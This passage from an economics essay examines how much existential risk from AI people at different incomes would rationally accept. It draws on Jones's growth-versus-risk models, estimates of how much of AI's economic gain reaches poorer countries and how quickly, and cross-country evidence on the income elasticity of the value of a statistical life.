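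The average of more than 8% that Leigh cites comes from ten million simulations in which Jones drew the uncertain numbers at random. The average rose to 18.4% when he gave modest weight to future generations. In the original runs, the best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP about two-thirds of the time. It was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, but there is little evidence for any of these values.

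Actual spending is so low that the conclusion could hold despite a large error. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times column, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, roughly three thousand times as much.

Jones's model also shows why small countries have little reason to act alone. With his baseline numbers for the United States, the first dollar that each person contributes buys about three dollars' worth of safety for the people paying. In a country with the same incomes but a tenth as many people, a dollar from each person would raise a tenth as much money, so it would buy them only about 30 cents' worth of safety. The country would spend nothing, even though its money would also protect billions of people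 elsewhere.

A large country may find safety worth paying for even if no other country contributes. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a "privileged group" and expect that great powers might provide some AI safety for their own reasons. That would reduce the shortfall but not remove it, since even a great power stops spending when the next dollar is no longer worth it to its own people.

Shulman and Thornley illustrate both points with the methods that American agencies use to assess road safety or pollution rules. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the US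 Department of Transportation, and with a 7% discount rate, the package is worth $646 billion to Americans alone, which is more than it costs. On assumptions they find more reasonable, its benefits are over 20 times its cost.

The same cut in risk would save at least five million lives worldwide. Shulman and Thornley point out that if the measures cost $1 trillion, they would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. Governments sometimes count effects on foreigners without an agreement to share costs. The Biden administration, for example, included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage done by carbon emissions.

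Most of the package has little to do with AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and much more for protection against pandemics. Their estimate of a tenth of a percentage point is a judgement about the whole package, so it doesn't show what the AI part would achieve. It gives better support to the general claim that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes than to any particular budget for AI safety.

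Safety spending and risk-taking can be hard to separate. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety research also makes AI more capable, and that some safety measures may need advanced AI to work. A government that pays for such research may speed up the technology it is trying to make safe. Foreigners would share the protection, but whether they gained from the extra speed would depend on their own cutoff.

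## How much of AI's economic benefit reaches other countries, and how fast

In the two-country example, foreigners' cutoff matched the developer's only if their income gain was 68% as large as the developer's in percentage terms. How much they would gain depends on the channels through which AI's benefits cross borders and on how many years the benefits take to arrive. Some of these channels can also carry losses.

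### How gains cross borders

AI's benefits reach other countries fastest through direct use. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a foreign AI model, often for free. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, mentions a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. Free apps suit that kind of use, but a business that wants AI to handle thousands of invoices a day has to pay, and the bills are becoming a burden even for rich companies.

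Cheaper imports help people who never use AI. If robots in China halve the price of a solar panel, a Kenyan household benefits no matter who owns the robots, but only if it can afford a panel at the lower price.

Ideas can spread without anyone paying for them. If AI finds a better way to grow sorghum, farmers in Mali can copy the method. AI itself can spread this way when models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their files. In *Unlocking the Potential* (2026), Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) accept that open models lower the cost of entry for African countries, but warn that the cloud services, data centres and chips needed to run advanced systems may remain expensive and concentrated in a few places.

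Profits from AI, and the taxes on them, mostly stay in the country where the developer is based. If a tutor in Lagos pays $20 a month for an AI model, the money goes to a foreign company, its shareholders and the government that taxes it. Some shareholders live outside the developer's country, but few live in poor countries.

### How much of the value do innovators keep?

Profits may be a small part of AI's economic benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got nearly all the rest. If AI follows this pattern, most of the benefit will spread well beyond the firm that develops it, as Barnett argued.

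The benefit may not spread as far beyond the country, however, since most of the customers in Nordhaus's data were also American. In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman studied cross-border benefits directly by comparing productivity in 22 mostly rich countries with their trading partners' spending on research. They estimated that about a quarter of the benefit of research in a large rich economy went to its trading partners. With Alexander Hoffmaister, they later also found substantial spillovers to 77 developing countries.

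If a quarter of the world's gain from AI went abroad, it would be shared among so many people that the pass-through would be only 19%. In the two-country example, the developer's citizens together gain about $41 trillion a year. If that were three-quarters of the world's gain, the remaining quarter would be about $13.6 trillion, or $1,800 for each foreigner, which would raise their annual consumption from $6,000 to $7,800. A pass-through of 68% would require nearly two-thirds of the world's dollar gain to go abroad. The share going abroad could be more than a quarter for AI, because Coe and Helpman's data end in 1990, when knowledge travelled largely inside machinery and other traded goods, and software now crosses borders in seconds.

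Wolfgang Keller's survey *International Technology Diffusion* (2004) gives a more optimistic figure, putting the foreign contribution to productivity growth at 90% or more in most countries. But a country can owe nearly all its growth to foreign ideas and still grow slowly. Coefficient Giving's essay gives the example of Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. If British income rose roughly twelvefold in that time, Mali's rose 2.4-fold, which is a pass-through of about 35% after two centuries. Other countries could also benefit this little, but Mali's experience is not a forecast for them, since South Korea did far better.

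### How AI could make other countries poorer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI could even leave whole countries worse off by reducing the value of what they sell.

In their model, a developing country owns only labour. It exports simple manufactured goods, such as textiles, and buys consumption goods with the proceeds. The rest of the world combines those exports with capital. A new technology then lets machines do some of the work. This raises world output, which makes every worker more valuable, but it also lowers labour's share of output. Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 while labour's share drops from 60% to 50%. Labour's income falls from 60 to 55, so the country, which has no other income, becomes 8% poorer. With the same drop in labour's share, output would have to rise by more than 20%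 for the country to gain.

The fall in wages may not last. Higher returns encourage people to build more machines, and in a model with only capital and labour, Korinek and Stiglitz find that this eventually raises wages above where they started. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, its owners may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off. A national government could tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can do this for the whole world.

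The same reasoning applies to natural resources. If AI helps factories and power grids use less oil, oil exporters lose income. Coefficient Giving expects countries that mine the materials for robots and data centres to gain, because demand for those materials should rise. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals. But the gains from mining may not reach most people. Rethink Priorities points out in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* that the Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply and is still among the poorest countries.

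Exporting manufactured goods made with cheap labour has been the most reliable way for poor countries to catch up, and Rethink Priorities fears that automation will end this route before most of them have used it. AI also does the call-centre work, data entry and basic coding that looked like alternatives. If these routes disappear, Ethiopia, for example, would never get the garment industry that would otherwise have made it richer, even though nobody's current income would fall.

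Market power could also keep the gains in the countries where AI firms are based. An AI model costs a lot to develop and very little to supply to one more customer, so a few "superstar" firms could serve the whole world. Korinek and Stiglitz expect those firms to be in a few powerful countries. If the firms faced little competition, they could keep much more than Nordhaus's 2.2%. Open-weight models limit what these firms can charge, at least for tasks that open-weight models do nearly as well.

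Money may also flow out of poor countries. If automated factories in Ohio earn high returns, savers in Nairobi and lenders in London will want to invest there, and Kenyan businesses will pay higher interest to borrow. The savers gain, but the businesses find it harder to buy the machines that would let them catch up.

Finally, a country's access to AI depends on decisions made abroad. Rethink Priorities reports that the United States and China have more than 90% of the computing capacity for the most advanced AI. A country that runs its hospitals or tax system on a foreign model could lose access in a trade dispute, or have to make concessions to keep it.

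### A model of delayed automation

Coefficient Giving's August 2026 essay estimates what happens if poor countries get the whole benefit of AI, but late. *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note by Latham-Proença (2026), gives the mathematics.

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as welding and filing taxes. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machines keep getting cheaper, so the automated share of tasks rises along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. In the central scenario, rich countries and China (the "frontier") go from today's level of automation to full automation in 15 years.

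Growth rises with automation because machines can build more machines, while the number of workers can't be increased on demand. Tasks that still need people slow the rest of the economy. Growth at the frontier starts at 2% a year and reaches 7.7% when machines have taken over half of the tasks people do now, 12.1% at three-quarters and 18% at full automation.

Developing countries follow the same S-curve D years later. The delay arises because machines cost more there and labour costs less. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run. It saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. The robot has to become much cheaper before anyone in Lilongwe buys it. The length of the wait is

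D = h × log₂(R),

where h is the number of years in which machine costs halve and R is how many times less favourable the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times less favourable, the lag is about ten years, which is the central assumption. R is smaller than the gap in wages because a low-paid worker often produces less per day, for lack of equipment or training.

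The lag matters more when growth is fast. A country ten years behind an economy that grows by 2% a year is about 18% poorer, but the gap is much larger if that economy grows by 18% a year. Once both groups have finished automating, the boost to annual growth is 16 percentage points. Ten years of that boost multiplies income by e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95, so after 25 years average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

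Over those 25 years, the lag costs the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China about $1.2 quadrillion, discounted at 4% a year. Shortening the lag from ten years to nine would be worth about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. Each further year cut would be worth more than the last, because it would bring forward income from a faster-growing economy.

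These losses from the lag are measured against immediate adoption of AI. Average income in the developing countries starts at $4,200 and would grow by 2.5% a year without AI, reaching about $7,800 after 25 years. The model's equations imply about $22,000 with AI and a ten-year lag, and about $108,000 with AI and no lag. Income with the lag is therefore about four-fifths lower than with immediate adoption, but nearly three times what it would be without AI. The comparison with no AI matters for the risk cutoff because W0 is welfare without AI.

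Coefficient Giving does not report pass-through, but it can be calculated from the equations. The table compares each group's income with what it would have been without AI.

| Years since the takeoff began | Frontier income multiplied by | Developing-country income multiplied by | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 20 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 19% |
| 25 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 39% |

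Averaged over the 25 years, developing countries get about 18% of the frontier's gain in log income. They would get about 50% if the lag were five years, and almost nothing if it were 20. If growth stayed at 18% a year, their share would reach 68% after 40 years and keep rising towards 100%. But after those 40 years the frontier would be about 150 times richer than it would have been without AI, which is hard to believe.

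### After the takeoff

Coefficient Giving describes four ways the gap could develop. If growth stays high everywhere, developing countries remain about five times poorer than they would have been without the lag. If the boost fades, they keep growing fast for a while after the leading countries slow down, and the gap closes. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening, and the leading countries might use their advantage to dominate the rest permanently. Or developing countries might grow faster than the leading countries and catch up while growth is still high.

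Pass-through eventually reaches 100% if the boost fades, because every country ends up with the same total gain, but a 60-year-old in Malawi may die before it arrives. Catching up during the boom would be better, but Coefficient Giving thinks that would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, whereas growth in its model comes from machines that someone has to buy and ship.

### How far to trust the model

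The 18% growth rate is the least certain input. Latham-Proença took it from a numerical scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which a fully automated economy invests 56% of its output. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, according to a footnote in the forum version of *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*. If AI added one point, a ten-year lag would leave developing countries only about 10% poorer than immediate adoption would. But a smaller boom would barely change pass-through, since both groups would gain less and the timing would be the same.

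The assumption that robots will do most physical work matters more. If AI automates only office work, people in poor countries could specialise in making things and sell them to frontier countries. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main argument would then be much less important. More of AI's economic benefit could reach other countries, because frontier countries would need foreign workers instead of replacing them.

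The model also has no trade, so it leaves out both cheap imported solar panels, which would raise living standards in Kenya even if Kenyan output stayed the same, and the falling export prices that worry Korinek and Stiglitz. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the balance probably differs between copper exporters and shirt exporters.

The full boost may never arrive. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. The few that caught up did so by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and AI might close off that option. Coefficient Giving agrees that its assumption is probably too optimistic.

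AI might also shorten the lag. For example, a Nigerian chemical plant short of engineers could ask an AI model for help. Coefficient Giving sees this as hopeful but doubts it would outweigh expensive machines, costly loans and unreliable electricity. Faster progress in AI would also shorten the lag if it made machines cheaper everywhere. In the model, if machine costs fell twice as fast, the takeoff and the lag would both halve, and average pass-through over 25 years would rise from 18% to about 58%. This makes a long lag after a very fast takeoff less plausible.

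### What earlier technologies suggest

The ten-year lag rests mainly on work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over two centuries. They distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people use it after that.

New technologies now reach countries much faster than they used to. Across all 25 technologies, it took an average of 42 years for a technology to reach a country after it was invented, and the slowest countries were more than 70 years behind the fastest. The internet took an average of six years. Slower countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after faster ones, and mobile phones about eight years after.

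The gap between countries in how intensively they use new technologies has widened, even as the gap in when those technologies arrive has narrowed. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for recent technologies. A country can get mobile phones within a few years of everyone else and still have far fewer per person. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half the population of sub-Saharan Africa. In a 2013 draft of *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri attributed at least two-thirds of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1800 to these changes in arrival and intensity.

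Coefficient Giving's ten-year estimate combines six to eight years for AI to reach poor countries with a few more to account for less intensive use. Latham-Proença calls this a conservative approximation and considers 15 or 20 years a real possibility. Adding years accounts for less intensive use only if poor countries eventually use AI as intensively as rich ones. If they stopped after automating half of the tasks that people do now, while frontier countries automated all of them, their boost to growth would level off at 5.7 percentage points instead of 16, and pass-through would never rise above about 36%.

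AI could spread faster than these earlier technologies did. They raised incomes gradually, so a country that was slow to adopt tractors lost a little each year. If the returns to AI were enormous, governments and firms would try harder to adopt it. That would speed adoption in countries that had been slow for lack of incentive, but less so in countries without reliable electricity or the money to buy machines.

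### Who uses AI now

Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. It bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Misra, Wang and colleagues, who developed the measure, found in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) that use correlated strongly with national income.

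| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), those for early 2026 from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and the latest from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely a year later. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's early-2025 level in late 2028,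 about three and a half years after the North did.

Averages for the Global South hide large differences between countries. TechCentral reports that in the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI was 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya and below 8% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. It also finds that, even after accounting for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries whose main languages have little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos.

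The total number of AI users is uncertain. Microsoft's worldwide figure of 18.8% implies about a billion working-age users, while the World Bank's *Making AI work* puts monthly users at more than three billion. If Microsoft's figure misses people who use AI only on their phones, it may understate use, especially in poor countries.

Counting users does not measure the economic benefit. A student in Kampala who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis and a bank in New York that uses AI to process every loan application both count as users, but only the bank's use directly raises output. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that people in poorer countries used its Claude models relatively more for coursework, while those in richer countries used them more for work. The lag in productive use is therefore probably longer than three and a half years.

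AI could also help people in ways that don't raise economic output. Rethink Priorities cites M-Pesa, the East African system for sending money by phone. It reduced poverty and helped families cope with bad years, although there is much less evidence that it made the economy more productive. A chatbot that tells a mother when a fever is dangerous could be just as valuable to her even if it adds nothing to GDP.

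In the IMF study, Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% to 2.1% over the next decade. The low figure assumes that present conditions continue, with few users, patchy electricity and many people working in farming. The high figure assumes that AI spreads faster and that governments remove many of these obstacles. In that case, AI would add about 4% to GDP in total, and some of the gains would be similar to those in advanced economies. For comparison, Rethink Priorities cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise overall productivity by 0.7% to 1.1% in a decade. Acemoglu studied the United States and used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it would put pass-through at about 20% to 30% under present conditions.

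The high figure may be possible. African countries largely skipped landlines and adopted mobile phones, and farming advice sent by text message has raised some farmers' yields and incomes by more than 10%. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, specialised tools to local languages and needs instead of trying to build the most advanced models. Such tools would bring part of the benefit sooner, but not the part that comes from automating industrial plants such as cement works.

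### Likely values for pass-through and lag

A lag of three or four years fits the data on current use of chatbots and other consumer services. Ten years is a reasonable central guess for automation that raises output, and five to 20 is plausible. The lag in poor countries could be longer if AI depends on robots, and shorter if most of its value comes from software and ideas.

Pass-through is probably positive for most countries but well below 100% for the first few decades. Three estimates point to roughly 20% or 30%: a quarter of the dollar gains going abroad, Coefficient Giving's model over its first 25 years, and the IMF's low estimate. They measure different things, so their agreement is partly luck. Still, reaching 68% in the first 25 years would require a much shorter lag than earlier technologies had. Even reaching 50%, which would be enough for people living on $2,000 a year, would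 require a lag of about five years in Coefficient Giving's central scenario. Pass-through could be negative for countries whose exports AI replaces.

If higher income were the only benefit, most foreigners would therefore accept less risk than the developer's citizens, and the global optimum would be lower than the national one. The main uncertainty that could weaken this conclusion is how much people gain from benefits that income statistics miss, such as free advice, cheaper goods and better medicine.

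## What extra income is worth to poor people, compared with survival

Foreigners who consume $6,000 a year need a pass-through of 68% before they will accept as much risk as Americans, but that figure depends on what a year of life is worth at different incomes. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to an average American and about four to someone on $6,000. If it were worth only two years of consumption to the poorer person, a much smaller rise in income would justify the same risk, but if it were worth ten, even full pass-through would not be enough.

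### How long to run a dangerous machine

In the simplest model in Jones's paper, AI is like a machine that people can run for as long as they choose. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g each year, and everyone faces a yearly probability δ (delta) of dying together. When they switch it off, the growth and the danger both stop. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v(c).

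This is the rule of thumb for small gambles, applied to each further year of running the AI.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of death each year. Using it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. For Americans, a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so they would use it. As they get richer, however, life becomes more valuable to them, and eventually the growth no longer justifies the risk.

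| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones made up the 1% yearly risk for illustration, and the results change abruptly when it changes. At a yearly risk of 2%, the AI is worth running only if a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. For Americans, a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so they would never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

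The rows of the table differ because v(c) rises at different speeds. If c is consumption as a multiple of the current American average, then under logarithmic utility v(c) is 6 plus the logarithm of c. It reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold, three times as much as American income per person has grown since 1870. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches ten after consumption rises by only 57%.

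This happens because utility has a ceiling when γ is 2. The utility of a year of life is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American level, so it never reaches 7. Doubling American consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and each further doubling adds half as much as the one before. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, every doubling adds 0.69.

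Jones confirms that the ceiling matters using a second model, in which people face a one-off risk and choose between growing at 2% a year without AI and at 10% with it. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. When he replaces the 10% growth with immediate infinite consumption, these cutoffs rise to 93%, 7.1% and 2.6%. Someone with γ at 2 would accept only about two percentage points more risk for infinite consumption than for 10% growth. If utility were exactly logarithmic, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is one reason economists often prefer values of γ above 1. All these cutoffs would be higher if they accounted for longer lives.

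### Would poorer people run it for longer?

Because v(c) rises with consumption, Jones expects poorer people, including those in the United States, to accept larger gambles. He adds in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person.

Suppose the AI carries a yearly risk of 2%, at which Americans in his model would never switch it on, and makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 4.1 years of consumption to someone on $6,000, which is below the limit of five. That person would run the AI for nine years, multiply their consumption by about 2.5 and accept a total risk of 16%. Someone on $2,000 would run it for 20 years and accept a total risk of 33%.

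With γ at 2, the same calculation gives implausible results. The highest risk of death worth taking to quadruple one's consumption would be 11% for an average American, 50% for someone on $10,000 a year and 94% for someone on $6,000. Hardly anyone on $6,000 a year would accept a 94% chance of death for an income of $24,000.

### A curve that fits only the rich

7 − 1/c turns negative when consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Since Jones sets the utility of death at zero, a year of life below that threshold would count as worse than being dead. The threshold rises to about $11,100 if γ is 3, and falls to about $100 with logarithmic utility, far below what anyone could live on.

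The higher lines would class the lives of a large part of humanity as not worth living. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) uses World Bank figures that put average consumption in 2007 at about $1,900 in China and $1,500 in India, even after adjusting for lower prices there. Most Americans of 1870 would also fall below the $5,700 line, if consumption has grown about as fast as income since then. Yet people in all these places made an effort to keep themselves and their children alive.

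Many people spend their whole lives below the level at which the calibration makes utility negative. The calibration therefore can't be defended on the grounds that people may put up with a few years of hardship in the expectation of better times and still have lives worth living overall.

The problem comes from extrapolating the curve too far. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at $40,000, which is reasonable for his question about Americans, but the calculation uses no evidence about people living on $2,000. When γ is 2 or 3, the curve bends so sharply that it gives absurd results at incomes well above $2,000.

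It fails even before utility turns negative. Jones points out that v(c) should not be less than one, because losing a year of life also means losing that year's consumption. With γ at 2, v(c) falls below one for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400.

One fix is to use a flatter utility curve, such as logarithmic utility. In a 2005 study of inequality between countries, the economists Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares set the curvature at 0.8, and their utility function turns negative only below an income of about $350 a year. But utility has no upper limit under either curve, so both bring back the conclusion that almost any risk is worth taking for enough wealth.

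The curvature of utility can vary with income. Suppose utility is logarithmic up to American consumption of $40,000 and follows the γ = 2 curve above it. The two curves meet smoothly at that point, where utility is 6. Poor people's lives are then clearly worth living, while rich people's utility still has a ceiling. An American would accept a risk of up to 11% to quadruple consumption, down from 18.8% with logarithmic utility throughout. For someone on $6,000 to have the same cutoff as the American, the pass-through would need to be 37%, down from 68%. A 37% pass-through would raise their consumption to about $10,000. The case for a higher global optimum is therefore stronger if rich people are close to the ceiling and poor people are not.

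### Why the income elasticity decides the matter

One way to check these curves is to look at the choices people make between money and risk of death. Jones's starting figure of $10 million is based on such choices. Economists call it the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL. Someone who would pay $600 to reduce their risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000 has a VSL of $6 million. Researchers estimate VSLs from surveys or from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs.

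Poorer people have a lower VSL in dollars. The risk cutoff depends on whether their VSL is lower by a larger or smaller proportion than their income. The *income elasticity* of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income is 1% higher. If the elasticity is exactly 1, someone with a tenth of an American's income has a tenth of the VSL. Both value a year of life at six years of their own consumption, and both need a lasting gain of 6% to accept a 1% risk of death. With an elasticity of 1.5, a year of life is worth only 1.9 years of consumption to the poorer person, who would accept the same risk for a gain of 1.9%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is worth 19 years, and the poorer person would be more cautious than the American.

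Jones's utility function implies an elasticity of γ + 1/v(c). For an average American, this is about 1.2 with logarithmic utility and 2.2 when γ is 2. Comparing these values with cross-country estimates can therefore show which curve comes closest to how people actually trade money against risk.

They can also give a cutoff directly. A 1% rise in consumption raises utility by 1/v(c) per cent, so one can add up the gains step by step from today's consumption. The next table does this for a fourfold rise, starting from Jones's figure of six for Americans and applying the same elasticity at every income. Its last column gives the pass-through at which someone on $6,000 would accept as much risk as an American.

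| Income elasticity | v(c) at $6,000 | Cutoff at $40,000 | Cutoff at $6,000 | Cutoff at $2,000 | Pass-through needed at $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 28% | 12% | 7% | 184% |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 21% | 21% | 21% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 4.1 | 18% | 25% | 31% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 15% | 35% | 53% | 31% |

### What the studies find

Hammitt and Robinson show how much the choice of elasticity matters with an example from sub-Saharan Africa, where income per person was about $1,900 in 2007. They begin with an American who would pay $630, or 1.4% of income, to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If the elasticity were zero, someone in sub-Saharan Africa with an income of $1,900 would also pay $630, a third of a year's income, which is hard to believe. The payment would be $130 with an elasticity of 0.5, $26 with 1.0, about $5 with 1.5 and about $1 with 2.0.

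Surveys and wage studies within rich countries usually find elasticities below 1, often between 0.4 and 0.6. But Hammitt and Robinson doubt that these apply to much poorer people. Studies of how the VSL changes as a country gets richer find far higher values. One estimate is 1.5 to 1.7 for the United States between 1940 and 1980, and another is 2.0 to 3.0 for Taiwan between 1982 and 1997. Attitudes to danger may also have changed over those years, so higher income may not explain the whole increase in the VSL.

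The most direct evidence on poorer countries comes from *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019). It found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, none of which is still low-income. When it compared their results with the American value of a statistical life (VSL), the implied income elasticity averaged 1.5 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.6.

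However, their method made an elasticity above 1 almost certain. Before calculating it, they discarded 12 of the 27 estimates as implausible because the VSL was less than 20 times national income per person or more than about 160 times, the American ratio. Any poorer country with a ratio below the American one has an elasticity above 1 by arithmetic. Because they ruled out higher ratios in advance, their result isn't evidence against the possibility that poor people would spend a larger share of their income on safety than Americans do, although it is reasonable to doubt that possibility.

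Other analyses find an elasticity closer to 1. Using survey data, *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) finds an elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. According to Robinson and colleagues, Masterman and Viscusi recommend converting an American VSL for use elsewhere with an elasticity of 0.85 for countries with incomes above about $8,800 and 1.0 for those below. On those figures, a year of life would be worth roughly eight years of consumption in every poorer country, and people there would be slightly more cautious than Americans.

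A different kind of estimate points the other way. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) uses a value of life to compare population growth with consumption growth. That value averages nearly three years of consumption across countries since 1960, half of Jones's figure for the United States today. The difference is consistent with life becoming more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, although the average covers poorer decades as well as poorer countries.

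The newest global estimates still depend heavily on the assumed elasticity. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 1.0 for its main results and tests 1.5 for low-income countries. People in those countries would pay about $36 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 if the elasticity is 1.0, and about $6 if it is 1.5. Pega and colleagues count only 17 studies from low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and they acknowledge that choosing the elasticity requires a good deal of expert judgement.

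In theory, the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) has an upper limit, because people should value their lives at no less than everything they expect to consume. Hammitt and Robinson put the future consumption of an average Kenyan adult at about $29,000. An elasticity of 1.5 gives a Kenyan VSL of $39,000, which is above that minimum, but an elasticity of 2.0 gives only $7,100. In Uganda and Mozambique, even 1.5 is slightly too high. This is further evidence against using γ = 2 to compare rich and poor countries, since it implies an elasticity above 2.

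An elasticity of 1.0 to 1.5 is therefore the most plausible for comparisons between rich and poor countries, and logarithmic utility, at about 1.2, falls within that range. At these elasticities, someone on $6,000 needs a pass-through of 31% to 100% to accept as much risk as an American. The likely pass-through over the first few decades is only 20% to 30%, so based on income alone, the average foreigner would accept less risk than an American. The poorest people could be an exception, since someone on $2,000 would need a pass-through of only 17% with an elasticity of 1.5.

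### A low value of life, or an empty purse?

A person's VSL depends on both how much they value another year of life and how badly they need the money, so a low VSL doesn't by itself show that poor people care less about staying alive. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth about $240,000 to an average American and $25,000 to someone living on $6,000 a year. This roughly tenfold gap arises mainly because an extra dollar is worth 6.7 times as much to the poorer person. The utility they get from a year of life is only about a third lower.

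As Hammitt and Robinson point out, someone on a very low income can also find many ways to live longer that cost far less than $630 for each 1-in-10,000 reduction in risk, and paying for those would soon use up the budget. A mother in Malawi may care about road accidents but have no money left for a motorcycle helmet after buying a mosquito net.

Poor people's need for money should count when estimating how much AI risk they would accept. If an extra $100 matters a lot to a poor person because it buys food, it matters just as much when it comes from AI. A low value of a statistical life (VSL) relative to income is therefore a reason to expect poor people to accept more risk for a given percentage gain in income. It doesn't imply that their deaths matter less, because how a planner should compare gains and losses between people is a separate question.

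The studies may still understate what safety is worth to poor people, because many poor households have little cash and cannot borrow. Someone might gladly give up 2% of their income every year for the rest of their life to be safer, yet be unable to find the money this month. Participants in the studies were asked about the immediate payment, whereas AI would bring a lasting rise in income.

The studies also measure what people would pay to remove a risk, while AI would impose one. It would be more natural to ask how much compensation people would want for accepting the risk, which, unlike what they would pay, isn't limited by how much money they have. Robinson and colleagues left out studies that asked this because economists generally consider the answers less reliable. They also note that the two kinds of answer often differ widely, for reasons that nobody understands well. If the difference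 is larger among poor people, the true elasticity is lower than the estimates suggest, and poor people would accept less risk than the table implies.

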